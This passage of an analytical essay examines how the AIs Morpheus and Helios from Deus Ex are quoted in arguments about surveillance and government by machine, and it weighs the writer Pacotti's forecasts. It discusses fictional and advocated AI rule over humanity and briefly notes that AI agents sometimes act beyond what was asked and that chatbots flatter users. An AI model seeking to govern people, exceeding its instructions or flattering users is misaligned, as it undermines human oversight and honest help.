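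Denton and Helios try again through ApostleCorp, which Denton founds with his brother Paul. It plans to spread microscopic machines through the population until everyone has abilities like Denton's and shares a connected consciousness. If the player helps, PC Gamer reports, the result seems to be a perfect society. This improves on the original offer, because a ruler connected to everyone would almost certainly know what they want. But people could no longer disagree in private, which would make opposition difficult. The Deus Ex Wiki describes a concept for a third game that would have made this ending the official one. Some fans were more skeptical of Denton's plan. In the plot outlined on Deus Ex: Machine God's *Voice acting* page, the infusion of machines is mandatory and the player sets out to sabotage Denton's "authoritarian design".

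The designers' early plans were closer to the fans' suspicion. An early pitch, reproduced in The Cutting Room Floor's *Prerelease:Deus Ex*, describes a "soulless machine" that offers an end to war, poverty, hunger and disease "at a terrible price", and includes the line "You alone can stop it", addressed to the player. But according to the Deus Ex Wiki, one early version let Denton choose to merge with Adam, an idea that developed into the finished ending. If so, Adam was already a villain the player could join.

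Spector also wanted to let the player side with Page. The team ran out of time, but a trace of the idea remains in the scene where Page begs for his life and offers Denton control of Europe. In the postmortem reprinted in the fan study *Deus Ex*, Spector describes a game about "player expression" in which players pursue their own goals and live with the consequences. He put it more directly in a statement reported in Wolens's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't thinking about politics*: "What I think is the right future for humanity is irrelevant." He said that what each player thought was what mattered.

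## How the lines are quoted in arguments about surveillance and AI rule

Players have quoted the game's AIs both for and against government by machine. Tom Francis defended Helios in PC Gamer as a choice of ending, but *Deus Ex Blockchain*, a post from about 2017 on the blogging site Steemit, argues for actual government by AI. Written by a player who had just finished the game, the post puts Morpheus's speech next to Helios's closing words and calls AI government "the only possible way for humanity". It argues that Trump and a team of wealthy businessmen couldn't look into every corner of the earth and understand what everyone needed, but a machine could.

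The author also wanted a safeguard that Helios never offers. The AI would run on a blockchain, a shared record that many separate computers maintain. If it became hostile, people could put 51% of those computers into an emergency mode and control the AI by direct vote. This would improve on Helios's offer, but whoever owned the most computers or coins might control the vote. Steemit's own blockchain later ran into this problem. Its users voted in proportion to the currency they held, and in March 2020 several exchanges used their customers' deposited coins to help the entrepreneur Justin Sun take over the network.

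Kotaku's *How Deus Ex Predicted the Future* (2014) presents the same speech as a warning and calls the Morpheus scene "chilling". The article came out a year after Edward Snowden revealed how much data the NSA was collecting. It wrongly treats the scene as nearly the only place where the game deals with mass surveillance. The article itself quotes a rebel leader complaining about surveillance in the first mission, and the game's ending depends on who controls the Aquinas Hub.

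In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, kwertyops saved a Hacker News comment in which the commenter offers the lines as "related pop sci-fi", not as a proposal or a warning. The commenter finds them fascinating for a game more than 20 years old.

The writers who quote these lines are players, forum commenters and games journalists. There is no sign of either AI's lines in policy documents or in the speeches of prominent figures, though nobody keeps a record of such quotations and one would be easy to miss. Elon Musk is a likely person to have quoted them, since *Deus Ex* is his favourite game according to Dodds (2022), in *Brain implants, dark conspiracies, and digital gods*. But Dodds uses the games to explain Musk, which isn't evidence that Musk uses them to explain AI.

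When technology executives cite fiction about powerful machines, they seem to prefer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a rich and peaceful civilisation. Boucher and McAvan list Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among Banks's declared readers, and argue that the novels' utopia helps to justify authoritarian politics today. Banks's machines are also funny and mostly kind, which makes them more appealing to an executive than Morpheus.

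### What goes missing

Morpheus says that God satisfied a need to be "observed and understood". *Deus Ex Blockchain* gives this as a need "to be watched", and Kotaku leaves out "and understood". Both omit the more believable half of the claim, which makes the rest sound more sinister.

People also quote the line about God as "God was a dream of government". Leaving out "good" removes the longing for a just ruler and makes God only an imaginary state, so the line could just as well be a complaint that religion exists to keep people under control. Morpheus may believe that too, but the original line doesn't mean that.

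The omission of JC Denton's replies matters more. The Hacker News comment and the Steemit post quote none of his replies to Morpheus. Kotaku keeps his remark about the dangers of indiscriminate surveillance and his doubt that anyone will worship software behind a camera, but leaves out his appeal to people's love of freedom. Readers who see only Morpheus's lines can't tell that they come from an argument, or that Morpheus was losing parts of it.

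Writers on Helios have been fairer to Denton, perhaps because the game makes the player respond to Helios's offer. In *Beyond Choices*, an undergraduate thesis from the American University of Armenia, Davtyan (2024) reports Denton's suspicion that human ambition lies behind the plan and Helios's answer that it has no ambition, but leaves out Denton's defence of democracy. He then asks how society might benefit from constant surveillance by something that knows all about its members, taking for granted that society would benefit.

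nulltheorem keeps the defence of democracy and puts it to an unusual use. The essay, which was online by May 2026, treats Denton's willingness to argue as proof that he has the values Helios lacks, so his objections become a reason to go ahead with the merger. This is clever, but it turns an argument for political competition into a qualification for ruling without any. After the merger, Denton would have nobody left to argue with.

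The essay also places Helios's description of itself as "stagnant" in the first conversation, though Helios uses the word only in the closing film, after Denton has agreed to merge. This makes Helios seem humble while it is still giving orders.

### Mixing up the AIs

A Hacker News commenter says the AI that "evolved to replace government" is called Daedalus, but the AI that wants to govern people in the game is Helios. Daedalus only watches them. The mistake is understandable, because Morpheus was the prototype for Daedalus, and Daedalus became part of Helios. But it suggests that a surveillance system would grow into a government on its own, whereas in the game this takes a botched attack and a merger that Everett didn't want.

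Davtyan mixes up two versions of Daedalus. He takes its character from the 1999 design document, in which it plans to save humanity, and then argues that Helios chose Denton because of a utopian goal inherited from Daedalus. The developers cut nearly all of that story, so he makes Helios's predecessor kinder than it is in the released game. Davtyan also lists Morpheus among the AIs that represent how independent technology can become, which is an odd choice because Morpheus is in a locked room without a network connection.

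Anyone who hasn't played the game could also easily attribute a quotation signed only "Morpheus" to the character in *The Matrix* (1999), released a year earlier. That Morpheus is a human rebel who frees people from the machines that have enslaved them, so a prophecy of machine gods would be out of character for him. Clear examples of this confusion are hard to find.

### How a speech becomes a forecast

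Vice introduced its interview with Pacotti by saying that the game "predicted trends in AI and surveillance", and its interviewer called the Morpheus conversation one of the game's most perceptive moments. Kotaku read Morpheus's remark about fame as a prediction of Facebook-stalking and of the Mail Online's success with celebrity gossip.

Morpheus puts fame in the past when it says, "First it was the gods, then it was fame". Celebrity gossip was already a large business in the 1990s, and the first series of *Big Brother*, which filmed volunteers day and night, began in the Netherlands nine months before the game's release. Morpheus was describing the world its writer lived in. Its forecast is that people will worship self-aware machines, but Kotaku's quotation ends just before that part.

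Morpheus also speaks in general terms and gives no dates, so readers can match its lines to whatever is in the news. Kotaku acknowledges that ten years earlier, the same article would have been about war. The game's New York skyline is an even clearer example because it has no Twin Towers. The article attributes this to memory constraints, but it looked like prophecy after the attacks of September 2001.

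When Kotaku Australia republished the article, it changed "Fourteen years later" to "More than a decade later" and cut a reference to playing the game "in 2014". These edits made the predictions look newer than they were. A reader complained that the article still treated 2014 as the present, and someone from the site replied that it had been the Easter long weekend.

Other writers see the game mainly as a record of its own time. SuperJump's *Conspiracy, Prescience, and Deus Ex* calls the plot eerily familiar, but only "with 2025 hindsight and a bit of selective cherry picking", and traces its paranoia to *The X-Files* and the early Internet. *Modern Artifacts*, a 2019 student thesis, says the game reflects debates in 2000 about globalisation and the growing power of economic institutions over political ones. In game studies, McKenzie Wark's *Gamer Theory* (2007) treats the possible endings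 as a map of the "military entertainment complex", Wark's term for a culture in which war and games have merged.

This is the better way to read most of the game. One of the other writers told Rock Paper Shotgun that its politics weren't a "thesis statement from the outset" and grew out of the different interests of the people working on it. Since the team didn't set out to make a single argument, it probably wasn't trying to make a single forecast.

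Some readers go further and treat the speech as psychology. On an undated web page, *AI on the conversation between Morpheus*, someone asks a chatbot how well the scene matches what AI really "thinks". The chatbot replies that AI doesn't seek to be worshipped, but that Morpheus's remarks about people needing systems of control are "accurate in describing human psychology". It offers no evidence for this, and chatbots often agree with whatever a user shows them, so the endorsement is weak.

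### What Pacotti expected

Pacotti told Kotaku that he "had no inkling" of anything like Facebook when he wrote the Morpheus conversation. He chose the game's treatment of terrorism, in which both sides fight with symbolic acts such as the attack on the Statue of Liberty, as its most accurate prediction. He also said "nothing is quite right" about the game's world, though he had trouble finding anything completely wrong.

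He does share part of Morpheus's view of people. He described a fundamental need "to be known, understood, and therefore assigned a proper place", and said that even teenagers on Facebook give up some power, either to their friends or to "our software overlords". Unlike Morpheus, he left out worship and punishment, which makes his version easier to accept. But his "therefore" is a large step, because a close friend can know someone thoroughly without assigning them a place.

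His expectations about AI were almost the reverse of the Helios story. In an interview from 2015 or 2016, he told Vice that he had expected AI to creep into daily life, helping people with mundane tasks while "subtly robbing us of decision-making power", as when drivers say that the GPS made them take a wrong turn. He thought AI would run much of the world, especially in business, with no ideology beyond "macroeconomics and logistics". Unlike Helios, which announces that it wants to govern and waits for an answer, a navigation app influences people's decisions without asking.

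That forecast has held up well. Software now chooses many people's routes and much of their news, and employers use it to screen job applications. Few of the people affected remember deciding to let software do this.

The database of "total awareness" was a safer guess, because Echelon already existed. In 2002, two years after the game's release, the Pentagon began a programme called Total Information Awareness to search huge collections of records for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off its funding the next year. Pacotti told Vice that he was surprised by how eagerly Western governments used such technologies to "anticipate rather than just investigate" wrongdoing.

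A reader commenting on the Kotaku Australia article pointed out that the game's conspirators needed an incredible AI to find out about everyone, and that the game had missed how real companies would persuade people to hand over the information themselves. Another reader replied that these methods go together, since somebody has to collect the data before an AI can mine it. Both readers have a point, but the real history differs from the game's because users gave up their information willingly.

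Pacotti's most doubtful forecast is that "a truly autonomous, self-motivated electronic intelligence" would probably not arrive until after 2052. That date now looks cautious at the very least, because AI agents in late 2026 already plan and carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. Pacotti could still argue that these agents are not "self-motivated", because people usually give them their tasks. But agents also choose intermediate goals and sometimes do things that nobody asked for, so this defence is weaker than it would have been in 2016.

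Pacotti also doubted that AI would take the form of a humanlike intelligence. Whatever is going on inside them, today's chatbots hold conversations much as people do, and companies build them from vast amounts of human writing. Morpheus, a talking machine that absorbs everyone's records and entertains visitors, resembles them more than the quiet business and logistics software Pacotti expected.

In 2014 he was already more worried about something the game had largely left out, the "falling economic worth of human beings". He said that automation was removing middle-class work that had once needed an ordinary human mind, and that the conspirators in a new version of the story would have to take this into account.

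### Behaving well and wanting to be watched

People who argue for surveillance in earnest usually claim that people behave better when they are watched, which differs from Morpheus's claim. In September 2024, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, described to financial analysts a system of police body cameras that transmit constantly, with AI to report any problem it detects. He expected this to restrain the police and thought that wider surveillance would restrain everyone else. "Citizens will be on their best behavior," he said, because the system would constantly record and report what was going on. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, also argued in June 2026 that surveillance improves behavior.

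This is Anna Navarre's argument from the UNATCO bulletin. It doesn't depend on anyone enjoying the cameras, since a thief who hates them may still avoid a shop that has them. Someone who enjoys being watched, such as a performer who loves an audience, may also behave terribly in front of others.

Ellison's claim is also easier to test than Morpheus's. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, followed more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, some of whom were randomly assigned cameras. They found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public. Ellison could reply that no AI was watching the footage from those cameras, and that officers would be more careful if they knew one always was. That may be true, but it wouldn't show whether the officers wanted to be watched.

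Morpheus's prediction that people will worship machines has real counterparts too. *thought experiment the deification of ai*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that an AI which weighs billions of variables and answers at once can seem as certain as an oracle, and that its gentle, personal manner makes talking to it feel like being heard and corrected by a priest. This explains how reverence might begin more convincingly than Morpheus does. Denton was probably right that nobody will worship software peering through a camera. But many people already confide in chatbots, which seem to offer the understanding that the shortened quotations leave out, though confiding in something is still far from worshipping it.

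Harris (2017), in *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had founded a church called Way of the Future to promote the worship of a god based on AI. Levandowski said there would be nothing to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human except a god. He would give it that name for its intelligence, rather than for watching and punishing people as Morpheus's gods did. The church never held regular meetings, and Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020, though he said in 2023 that he was reviving it.
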